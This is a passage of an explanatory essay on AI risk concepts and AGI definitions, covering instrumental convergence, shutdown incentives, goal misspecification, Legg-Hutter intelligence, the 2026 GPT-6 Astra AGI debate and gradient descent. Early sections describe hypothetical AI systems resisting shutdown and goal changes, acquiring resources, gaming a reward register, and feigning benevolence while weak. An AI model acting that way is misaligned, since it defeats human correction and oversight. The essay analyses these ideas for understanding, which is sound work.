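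The same reasoning applies to other things that help with chess. The robot can find better moves with more computing power, so it has a reason to get more. If someone reprograms the robot to play draughts, it will win fewer games of chess, so it has a reason to protect its current goal. Yudkowsky and colleagues compare this to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die.

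Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected advanced systems of any design to have them unless the designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests a psychological urge, whereas most people file tax returns for good reasons without feeling any urge to do so. His version, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that certain intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

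Modest goals don't necessarily solve the problem. A machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking that it had made 32, and keep acquiring equipment to check again, as long as this didn't interfere with its other goals. But a few goals would discourage a machine from acquiring resources. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of a goal to use as few resources as possible.

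Burden and colleagues summarise a result by Nate Soares and others that shows why it is difficult to make a shutdown button work by giving the machine points for letting people press it. The machine has a reason to resist shutdown if it earns too few points for it, and a reason to behave so badly that people press the button if it earns too many. If the designers balance the points exactly, the machine has a reason to take large risks, because it can force a shutdown whenever a gamble turns out badly.

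**The difficulty of stating goals.** One simple mistake is to specify a measurement instead of the thing it measures. If the chess robot's goal is to make the number in its "games won" register as large as possible, the easiest way is to change the number without playing. Goals about the outside world, which Omohundro thought would avoid this problem, can also go wrong. Burden and colleagues give the example of a machine told to cure cancer that forces huge numbers of people into unethical experiments, which fits the instruction but isn't what anyone meant by it.

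Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that human values are "extremely complicated" and that people can't see this complexity by introspection. A complete list of these values would also go out of date. They suggested that a machine with the moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They thought it might be better to build a machine that learns human values by observing people and asking questions.

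*Complexity of value*, a LessWrong page, points out that this premise is separate from the orthogonality thesis. If "do the right thing" were almost as easy to specify as "make diamonds", it might be easy to build a good machine even though bad ones were possible.

In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that a superintelligent machine could endanger humans without being hostile, because almost any final goal would lead it to want the resources they depend on. They add that humans might be no more able to negotiate with it than chimpanzees are with humans. Good behaviour in tests wouldn't prove that the machine was safe. Yudkowsky and colleagues note that a machine with a bad goal might imitate benevolence while it was weak, since people would otherwise destroy it.

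The argument is more convincing about how a catastrophe could happen than about how likely one is. The first premise is only about what machines can become, and the third covers most goals, not all. The conclusion also depends on the machine's situation. Bostrom concedes that an agent may find expansion not worth the effort if it has no easy way to obtain resources or has equally powerful competitors. The argument applies most strongly to a machine with an open-ended goal and no serious rivals.

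### Can't any behaviour count as pursuing a goal?

Thirty coin flips produce one of about a billion possible sequences. Someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and exerted 30 bits of optimisation power to get it. By the same logic, a stone is extremely good at achieving the goal of staying where it is. If everything maximises something, we can't predict anything about a machine by calling it a maximiser.

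Yudkowsky replies that we should attribute a goal to a system only if doing so shortens our description of what it does. Stating that the mind wanted this particular sequence takes as many bits as listing the flips. By contrast, "this program plays to win" is a short description that lets us predict the results of hundreds of chess games, even if nobody can predict the individual moves. The attribution must also improve on simpler explanations. If a coin always lands heads, saying so is enough, and we don't need to add that it wants to.

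This deals with stones and coins, but a description that works in familiar situations can fail in others. The description "plays to win" predicts Deep Blue's moves, but nobody should expect Deep Blue to bribe its opponent. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, uses this point against Omohundro. A chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of positions and moves that its programmers defined. More computing power lets the program search that set more deeply, but the set doesn't include the program's off switch.

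The objection is right about Deep Blue. Omohundro's robot is different because it would have to represent its own hardware and the person near the switch, and choose among actions that affect them. The argument therefore covers systems that model the wider world and act in it. Many excellent optimisers, including the route-planning software, don't do that. Whether networks trained for one task come to pursue goals in this wider sense is a separate question about training.

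### Systems with no single goal

Humans are the most generally intelligent species we know of, and they don't obviously maximise anything. Burden and colleagues observe that people often act on anger or sadness and make poor decisions, so human-level intelligence can't require consistently pursuing one objective. Perhaps advanced machines won't have a single objective either.

Omohundro expected competition and self-improvement to remove such inconsistencies. He described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. If this person will pay $1 for each move to a preferred city, after three moves they are back where they started, $3 poorer and willing to go round again. A system can avoid this kind of loss only if it acts as though it were maximising a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. A self-improving machine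 would look for such weaknesses in itself and have a reason to fix them. A utility function can include many concerns, so a machine that likes both chess and draughts can have one, as long as it weighs the two consistently.

Bostrom accepts most of Omohundro's conclusions but does not fully accept this step. An agent that never meets anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort. So there is no general reason to expect agents to be perfectly consistent.

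The case for danger probably doesn't depend on the machine having a utility function. People have muddled and conflicting goals, and most of them still try to earn money and stay alive, because both help with nearly everything they care about. A machine with several loosely related long-term goals would have similar reasons to gain resources and keep itself running. It would be less predictable without a utility function, because one goal might override another when designers were relying on it, or might hold back behaviour they feared.

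### Is intelligence one quantity?

Universal intelligence ranks every agent on a single scale, but the ranking can depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In the formal version, the choice is which simple universal computer runs the program. Suppose that in another language the shortest descriptions of environments A, B and C take 1, 3 and 4 bits instead of 1, 2 and 3. The specialist still gets 0.5, but the generalist drops to about 0.41, so the specialist now ranks higher.

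Legg and Hutter acknowledged this problem and found no elegant solution. They expected the choice of computer to matter little for highly capable agents, as long as the computer was simple. Hibbard (2008) argued that the measure is biased unless one restricts which computers are allowed, and proved a "no free lunch" result for a version with finite machines. Such results show that no method beats any other when averaged equally over all possible problems. For every world in which the past is a good guide to the future, there is another in which it is an equally bad one. An agent is therefore intelligent only relative to a judgement about which environments count.

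Optimisation power has a similar weakness, because it depends on how one counts the possible outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of several alternatives, assumes a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the system were absent or took some standard action, so the results depend on the default chosen.

These problems are serious for anyone who wants an exact score, but they matter less to the argument about risk, which depends only on a machine outperforming people at the things that bring power, such as planning, persuasion and research. Yudkowsky warned in 2006 against imagining superhuman AI as "book-smarts-in-a-box", good at chess and mathematics but not at dealing with people. But if intelligence is several abilities, a machine might be like that, at least for a while, and it would be much less dangerous than its mathematical ability suggested.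 A high universal score is also not the same as the power to take over the world. Legg and Hutter weren't even sure that humans would score especially high on their scale, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

### A definition that ignores how a system works

Legg and Hutter's formula "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent". It can score any system that receives information and acts, whether the system consists of rules, trained weights or a person pushing buttons. Omohundro told his audience he didn't care whether a system used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because the same pressures would apply to all of them. Yudkowsky went further and wrote that talk about "AIs" was really about "optimization processes in general", in which he included natural selection.

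Today's systems might differ from the ones early safety writers had in mind in several ways, but only narrowness clearly matters to these definitions. It lowers a system's universal intelligence, as in Deep Blue's case. Opacity makes no difference, and neither does whether the developers were aiming at human level. Speed counts in Legg and Hutter's formula only if the environment penalises slow answers.

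An agent needs to adapt to unfamiliar environments to get a high score, but it doesn't have to be produced by training. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical design that Hutter wrote down as an equation and that nobody could run. AIXI considers every environment that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. An image classifier, by contrast, may get all its abilities from training and still be unable to adapt once its weights are fixed.

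AI therefore still fit this conception when the field moved from written rules to trained networks. Yudkowsky had already considered systems that their makers didn't understand. In the 2006 draft, he wrote that hoping a trained neural network will turn out to be intelligent is like alchemy. He also described how catastrophe could follow if researchers keep adding working algorithms without understanding how the combined system works, but still believe it will be friendly.

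The remedy he and his colleagues proposed in 2010 did depend on how a system works. They hoped to guarantee what a machine was trying to do, even if they couldn't guarantee that it would succeed. They wrote that nobody can tell by inspecting Deep Blue that it will beat Kasparov, but that an inspection might show that it searches for winning positions. Such an inspection is feasible when programmers have written the search and the scoring rule themselves, but in a trained network the goal isn't written in any line of code.

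## Human-level, general and superhuman AI

Legg and Hutter's formula combines the range and level of an agent's abilities in a single number. Terms such as "human-level AI", "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence" also combine the two, usually without a formula. Whether AI safety has stopped studying human-level general systems depends on what counts as such a system.

### Breadth and performance

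A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone alive and can't do anything else. The first large language models could attempt almost anything that people can put into words, but did much of it badly. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article from September 2026, uses this contrast to show that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. Here is roughly where four systems fall:

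| System | Breadth | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic | Far beyond any person |
| Chess engine | One game | Beyond any person |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Almost any task in text | Below most adults on most tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Text, code, mathematics and the use of ordinary software | Beyond most experts on some tasks, unreliable on others |

The last row is awkward because a system with many abilities, unlike a chess engine, has a different level of performance for each. OpenAI's Astra, released on 3 September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks in ordinary computer programs. Most adults would find the computer tasks much easier than the mathematics. Researchers call such an uneven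 set of abilities "jagged".

"Human-level" is ambiguous for the same reason. The EA Forum's reference page *Artificial intelligence* distinguishes two senses. In the stronger sense, a machine must match a typical person in every ability that makes up human intelligence. In the weaker sense, its abilities only have to be as good as a person's in total, so brilliance at mathematics could make up for a poor memory. The weaker sense requires some way of weighing abilities like these against each other, and it is unclear what would justify any particular weighting.

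### Where "AGI" came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". He was concerned about war between countries rather than a machine with the wrong goal. He worried that if two roughly equal powers could fully automate weapons production, each would feel pressure to build up its weapons first, and perhaps to strike first.

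Hardly anyone noticed the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) until a book title popularized it. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg later developed the universal intelligence formula with Hutter and co-founded DeepMind.

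The obvious alternative to "AGI" was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used. Goertzel objected that it implied existing systems were weak, which seemed wrong in the case of Deep Blue, and that philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines can have minds. An advantage of "AGI" was that it recalled the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel admitted that "general" was also a problem, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others.

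At that time, people used the term mainly to distinguish what Goertzel's circle wanted to build, which would have a much wider range, from existing programs that filtered spam or detected credit-card fraud. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, "people thought you were a nutcase" if you talked about building real thinking machines.

The original group also required more of AGI than most people do now. In *The term AGI is almost useless* (2026), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, quotes Pennachin and Goertzel's definition, which requires a program to control itself autonomously, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions". She compares it with definitions from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that mention only performance. Companies kept the term when they made AGI their official goal, but no longer required a program to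 have thoughts and feelings of its own.

### Definitions based on jobs and effects

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom needed a clearer term for their 2012–2013 survey of AI experts. They chose "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that does at least as well as a typical human in most professions. They wanted a definition based on behaviour that avoided the idea of a general "human level", and a new name without an existing meaning. The definition still isn't perfectly clear. For surgery, the comparison must be with a typical surgeon, since a typical human can't perform it.

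The new name soon acquired a second meaning. In later surveys, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, used it for the point at which machines can do every task without human help, and do it "better and more cheaply" than people. This definition is much harder to meet than the first, because it replaces "most" with "every" and "as well as" with "better and more cheaply". The forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, which collects such terms, objects that this event would come after the ones people should be watching for.

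In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" by its effects on the world rather than by comparison with humans. He used the term for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. A collection of systems could do that by speeding up science, even if none of them could hold a conversation. A machine that matched people at everything could still change little if it cost too much to run. The definition focuses on what funders and governments care about, but nobody can tell whether a new model meets it on the day the model is released.

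In its 2018 charter, OpenAI used AGI to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties the term to paid work, which people can observe, and "highly autonomous" excludes a tool that needs a person to direct every step. People can still disagree about whether a system meets the definition. The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did, and in early 2026 Ajeya Cotra replied in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that it didn't.

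AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, explains why such disputes are hard to settle. Whether AI outperforms people at most work depends on the world as well as on the AI. If society doesn't let machines run large medical experiments on people, no machine can do everything a medical researcher does, however capable it is. The mix of valuable work also changes. If machine translation becomes almost free, translation makes up a smaller share of that work, and people move to jobs that machines can't yet do.

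Purely financial definitions are easier to check but have less to do with intelligence. METR's *AGI*, a briefing on the term, lists two: $100 billion in profits, a definition which comes from a reported agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, and world economic growth of 10%. A company could meet the first with a narrow product that sold very well.

### Definitions based on tests

In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind that included Legg proposed "Levels of AGI". They wanted to replace a single finishing line with a series of stages, and to rate breadth and performance separately. A system counts as general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Its level depends on how it compares with people who have the relevant skill:

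| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None claimed | Calculator software |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
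| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, a modern chess program |

The team put the calculator at Level 0 because they didn't regard it as AI, even though it beats everyone at arithmetic. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which reproduces part of the scheme, marks a general system at the Virtuoso level as "not yet achieved".

Two sources disagree about how the scheme, which was designed to prevent confusion, classes current AI systems. METR reports that the scheme classes chatbots such as ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that it classes current systems as competent narrow AI and not as AGI at any level. Both readings have some basis, because the original paper rated chatbots as emerging overall but rated the best language models as competent at a few things, such as writing short essays.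 METR's reading is the better answer to whether the team thought some kind of AGI existed in 2023.

The levels also came without tests for measuring them. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), researchers at Google try to fill this gap with a list of human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had taken a similar approach in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). By their definition, an AGI must at least equal "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they drew on psychology to specify what that involves.

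Their starting point was the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts the abilities that intelligence tests measure into broad groups. One standard version has 16. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and built ten domains for machines from the rest. Each domain is worth ten points out of 100:

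| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

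Because each domain has a maximum score, extraordinary mathematical ability can't compensate for an inability to store memories. But the total can still mislead, so the individual scores are more informative. A system with full marks in nine domains and none for storing memories would score 90, which looks close to AGI, although it would be unable to learn its job.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also doesn't specify whether a system need only do well when prompted. An employee who worked only when prompted would not seem very versatile. Another difficulty is that the ten domains reflect how abilities group together in people. Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose language and still play chess or do mathematics, whereas language models show no clear separation between language and reasoning. A list of human abilities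 may therefore be useful for checking whether a machine could replace a person, but a poor guide to where the machine will fail.

### Superintelligence and its three forms

In his 2014 book, Bostrom defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition is high on both scales, so it excludes Deep Blue. (The US government's "Super Intelligence", by contrast, covers everything that federal law calls AI.) It doesn't specify how the system works, but Bostrom described three forms that it could take:

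- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a simulated brain running at 10,000 times normal speed, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group or system across many general fields. The members don't need to be exceptional individually.
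- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. It could understand things that no number of people could work out, much as no number of chimpanzees could work out calculus.

The distinction matters because a system at human level in the ordinary sense could become superhuman just by running faster or in more copies. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". The pioneers of AGI expected machines to reach it and then surpass it.

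Many people now use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published by the US Marine Corps University, treats "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" as one thing and defines it almost exactly as Bostrom defined superintelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or even something with a soul. People who use the word that way will deny that a system is AGI if it is only broad and useful.

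### How wording changes a forecast

In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Some estimated when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about what would be technically feasible, not what employers would adopt.

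The combined forecasts in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, although the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. The later date for occupations is odd because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The previous survey, in 2022, found the same pattern, with dates of 2060 and 2164.

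The wording of the definitions may not explain the whole gap. Before the question about full automation, respondents considered particular jobs one at a time, which may have reminded them of obstacles. The question about tasks also told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Still, these are all differences in how the survey put the question, not in what machines could do. The dates are three years old and are weak evidence of what researchers expect now. The gap between them is a reason to distrust any claim that "experts expect AGI by" some year unless it gives the exact question.

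### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI presented Astra to journalists, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that people might later date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, Information Age, 2026). A few days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

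Brockman was less definite than the headlines suggested. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He recalled that OpenAI had expected a moment that everyone would recognise. Huang has an obvious commercial interest in declaring that AGI has arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was his second such announcement of the year.

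The most cited evidence was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the aim, and then win. The non-profit ARC Prize designed the games to test how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar. It defines AGI similarly, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

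Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two set-ups. In the standard one, used for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it had written for itself. The other also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories so that it could keep using them. The higher-scoring set-up also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

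The amount of reasoning mattered much less once Astra could keep its reasoning. In the standard set-up, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across six settings for how much the model reasons, but when Astra could keep its reasoning, they never fell below 96.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect with an earlier model.

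The higher figure seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human players don't lose their train of thought between moves. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and Astra, with its reasoning preserved, needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure even after AI could win the games. The lower figure is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to pass in the standard set-up too.

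Neither figure settles whether Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most jobs. ARC Prize itself wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop said there was not yet enough evidence to call Astra AGI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test covers only one part of intelligence. He was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

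The AGI Society, a research association, then compared Astra with the tests for AGI that researchers have proposed over the decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI" and notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition or a threshold. The proposed tests range from Turing's imitation game to a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would treat success at eight as strong evidence of AGI. Nobody had tested Astra on some of the abilities these tests cover.

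The society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

Three people with long experience of the subject told Musser quite different things:

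- **Agüera y Arcas** thinks AGI arrived years ago, with language models. Predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a model trained to do it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He and Peter Norvig had already argued in 2023 that AGI was here.
- **Joscha Bach**, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks today's models don't qualify. A truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better.
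- **Goertzel** had been using Astra and found that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark.

By Goertzel's account, Astra resembles a limited version of Bostrom's speed superintelligence, since it does some of a skilled person's work faster than the person could. He doesn't think this is enough for AGI, which shows how far the scales for superintelligence and AGI have diverged.

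### Was the concept ever usable?

One explanation for this disagreement is that "AGI" never had a coherent meaning. People complained about the term well before any system came close to AGI. In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that discussions of AGI tended to be pointless because most people had "radically different definitions" (New Savanna, *A note on AGI as concept*, 2022). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

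Narayanan and Kapoor give a stronger argument for this view. People care about AGI because of the effects they expect it to have, but they have to define it by properties of the system, which are only loosely connected to those effects. They think AI's effects on the world don't change suddenly at any level of ability, so any threshold would be arbitrary. Agreeing on a definition would end the argument about the word, but a government or business would still have to work out what to do.

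The other explanation is that the concept was precise enough while AGI was far off. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared it to "the Bay Area" as a destination. Someone driving from New York can head there for days before having to choose between San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose. Toner similarly calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" that was useful to point at from far away. She thinks today's systems are inside it, because they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. If AI had improved evenly at everything, a system might have met all the definitions at about the same time, but it has improved faster at some things than at others.

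This second account better explains why the argument became so heated only recently. In 2005 every definition of AGI excluded spam filters, so it mattered little that researchers disagreed about the term's meaning. The disagreement is about which property to measure, so people cannot settle it by agreeing on a threshold, as they could settle borderline cases of "tall" by agreeing on a height. Agüera y Arcas is talking about the range of tasks a system can attempt, and Bach about how much data and computing it needs to learn them, so they could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

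It therefore seems too strong to call the concept incoherent. Several of the definitions are clear enough to apply. For example, GPT-5 was not AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' standard. The problem is that one term covers several milestones, some of which AI has reached. Irving's comparison fits because Oakland and San Jose are both real places, and a driver can be in one without being in the other.

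*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses a general measure, describing progress as an increase in a hypothetical Legg-Hutter score. Toner prefers to name the specific change someone expects, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Either description is more informative to safety researchers than "AGI". For example, a machine that depends on people to run its power stations has a reason to keep them alive, however well it does on an intelligence test.

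## AI as a system that learns patterns: learned, narrow, fast and opaque

Describing AI as a fast, opaque pattern-learner classifies systems mostly by how they come to behave as they do and how well people can understand them. A hand-written program and a trained network that gave the same answers would score the same on any test for AGI, but this description distinguishes between them. Some parts of it fit the systems of 2026 much better than others.

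### Learned

Graham's spam filter got its numbers by counting words, while a neural network gets its numbers, called weights, by gradient descent. This procedure measures the network's error and then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

The smallest possible example has one weight. Suppose the weight is 2 and the input is 3, and the network multiplies them, so it predicts 6. The target, meaning the correct answer, is 9. One step of training goes like this:

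1. Measure the error. A common choice is the squared difference, (6 − 9)² = 9.
2. Work out how the error changes as the weight changes. For a weight w the error is (3w − 9)², and its slope is 2 × (3w − 9) × 3. At w = 2 the slope is −18. The minus sign means that a larger weight would reduce the error.
3. Move the weight against the slope, by a small fraction called the learning rate. With a rate of 0.01, the new weight is 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18.

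The prediction is now 2.18 × 3 = 6.54, and the squared error has dropped from 9 to about 6.05. Each further step closes 18% of the remaining gap, so after ten steps the prediction is about 8.59. The steps have to be small because with a learning rate of 0.2, the weight would jump to 5.6 and the prediction to 16.8, further from 9 than where it started.

Real networks have many more weights. The network in 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels, so it has 784 inputs. With two middle layers of 16 units each, it already has about 13,000 parameters. Backpropagation calculates all the slopes, which indepth.dev's *How neural networks learn* calls gradients. The same kind of update then changes every parameter at once. A large language model is trained the same way, with billions of parameters. Its error is low when it gives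 a high probability to the word that comes next in the text.

Nobody can explain the value of one weight among billions the way they can explain why the single weight ends up near 3. This is what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mean when they write that modern AIs are "grown, not crafted" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. A Lawfare article on the book describes the fact that AIs are grown rather than crafted as one of the core sources of danger in their argument.

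Engineers do write readable code, but *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page on the book's website, points out that this code adjusts the numbers and is not the AI itself. This distinction explains a common disagreement. An engineer who hears "nobody understands what goes on inside an AI" may take it to mean that nobody understands the training process, and reasonably object.

The phrase is mostly fair, though the same page is a little inaccurate when it describes gradient descent as "trial and error". Gradient descent calculates which way to move every weight rather than guessing. "Trial and error" better describes how engineers test new designs. "Grown" can also suggest that developers have less control than they do. They choose the data, decide what counts as an error and train the model further when they dislike the result. But they can't fix a fault by editing a line of code, because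 faults don't come from a single line.

The readable spam filter shows that a learned system isn't necessarily "grown" in this sense. The systems of 2026 are also not entirely learned. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that the best models work partly because ordinary software often guides them and checks their outputs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on Lean, a program in the symbolic tradition that checks each step of a mathematical proof by fixed logical rules.

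### Narrow

The image network that won the 2012 contest ended in a layer with one output for each of its 1,000 categories. Given an object outside those categories, it still divided its probability among the same 1,000 labels. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could only play Go. Its successor AlphaZero used one general algorithm to learn chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each resulting system was still narrow.

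Michael Jordan, who made the remark about Wiener, argued in a 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, that most of what the public called AI was machine learning, and that imitating human intelligence was neither close nor the most urgent problem. His main example is a prenatal scan. A geneticist saw white spots near the baby's heart and put the risk of Down syndrome at 1 in 20. Jordan traced the statistic to a British study from a decade earlier that used a lower-resolution scanner, and concluded that the spots were probably noise that the newer machine picked up. The baby was healthy. People had used a statistic from one hospital at another without the information they needed to interpret it, and no machine involved had a goal or anything like a mind. Jordan wanted an engineering discipline that would prevent such failures on a large scale.

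The example is still apt, but Jordan also listed what the field then lacked, including systems that bring meaning and reasoning to language and systems that set and pursue long-term goals. Language models now do much of this, at least outwardly, and they came from the same kind of training as the narrow systems.

The task changed with language models. An image classifier can only choose from its list of labels, whereas a language model continues a text, and people can write almost any task as a text to continue. Asking a model to continue "The French for cheese is" tests its French, and "17 + 26 =" tests its arithmetic. If a detective story breaks off just before the detective names the murderer, a good guess at the next word depends on having followed the clues. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument on their website, replying to the objection that AIs are "just predicting the next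 token" by saying that predicting tokens requires understanding the world. That is too strong as a general rule, because training rewards any method that predicts well, and a model could answer a common sum like 17 + 26 from memory. The argument is more persuasive for sums and stories that nobody has written before.

As a result, developers don't know in advance everything a language model can do. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that creators and users keep discovering new abilities in large models, even years after training (quoted in testingthewaters, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026). The 2012 network could only assign pictures labels from a fixed list, so its developers knew every possible output in advance.

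"Narrow" therefore doesn't describe the systems that now get most attention, though it still describes many others. AlphaFold, for example, which predicts protein structures, is learned, opaque, very useful and narrow.

### Fast

Speed can mean how soon an answer arrives or how much a system produces in a given time (throughput). The relevant human limits are reading and writing speed. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* puts silent reading of English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. Dhakal and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, found that volunteers typed about 52 words a minute.

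Language models produce text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Speeds vary several-fold between models and services, but one copy of a model producing 100 tokens a second would write about 75 words a second.

| | Words a minute |
|---|---|
| Person typing | 52 |
| Person reading | 238 |
| One copy of a model at 100 tokens a second | 4,500 |
| 1,000 copies | 4.5 million |

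It would take about 19 people, reading without a break, to keep up with one copy of a model, and about 19,000 to keep up with a thousand copies. Most of the advantage comes from copying. Training a second surgeon takes as long as training the first, but anyone who has a model's weights can run another copy as soon as they have the chips.

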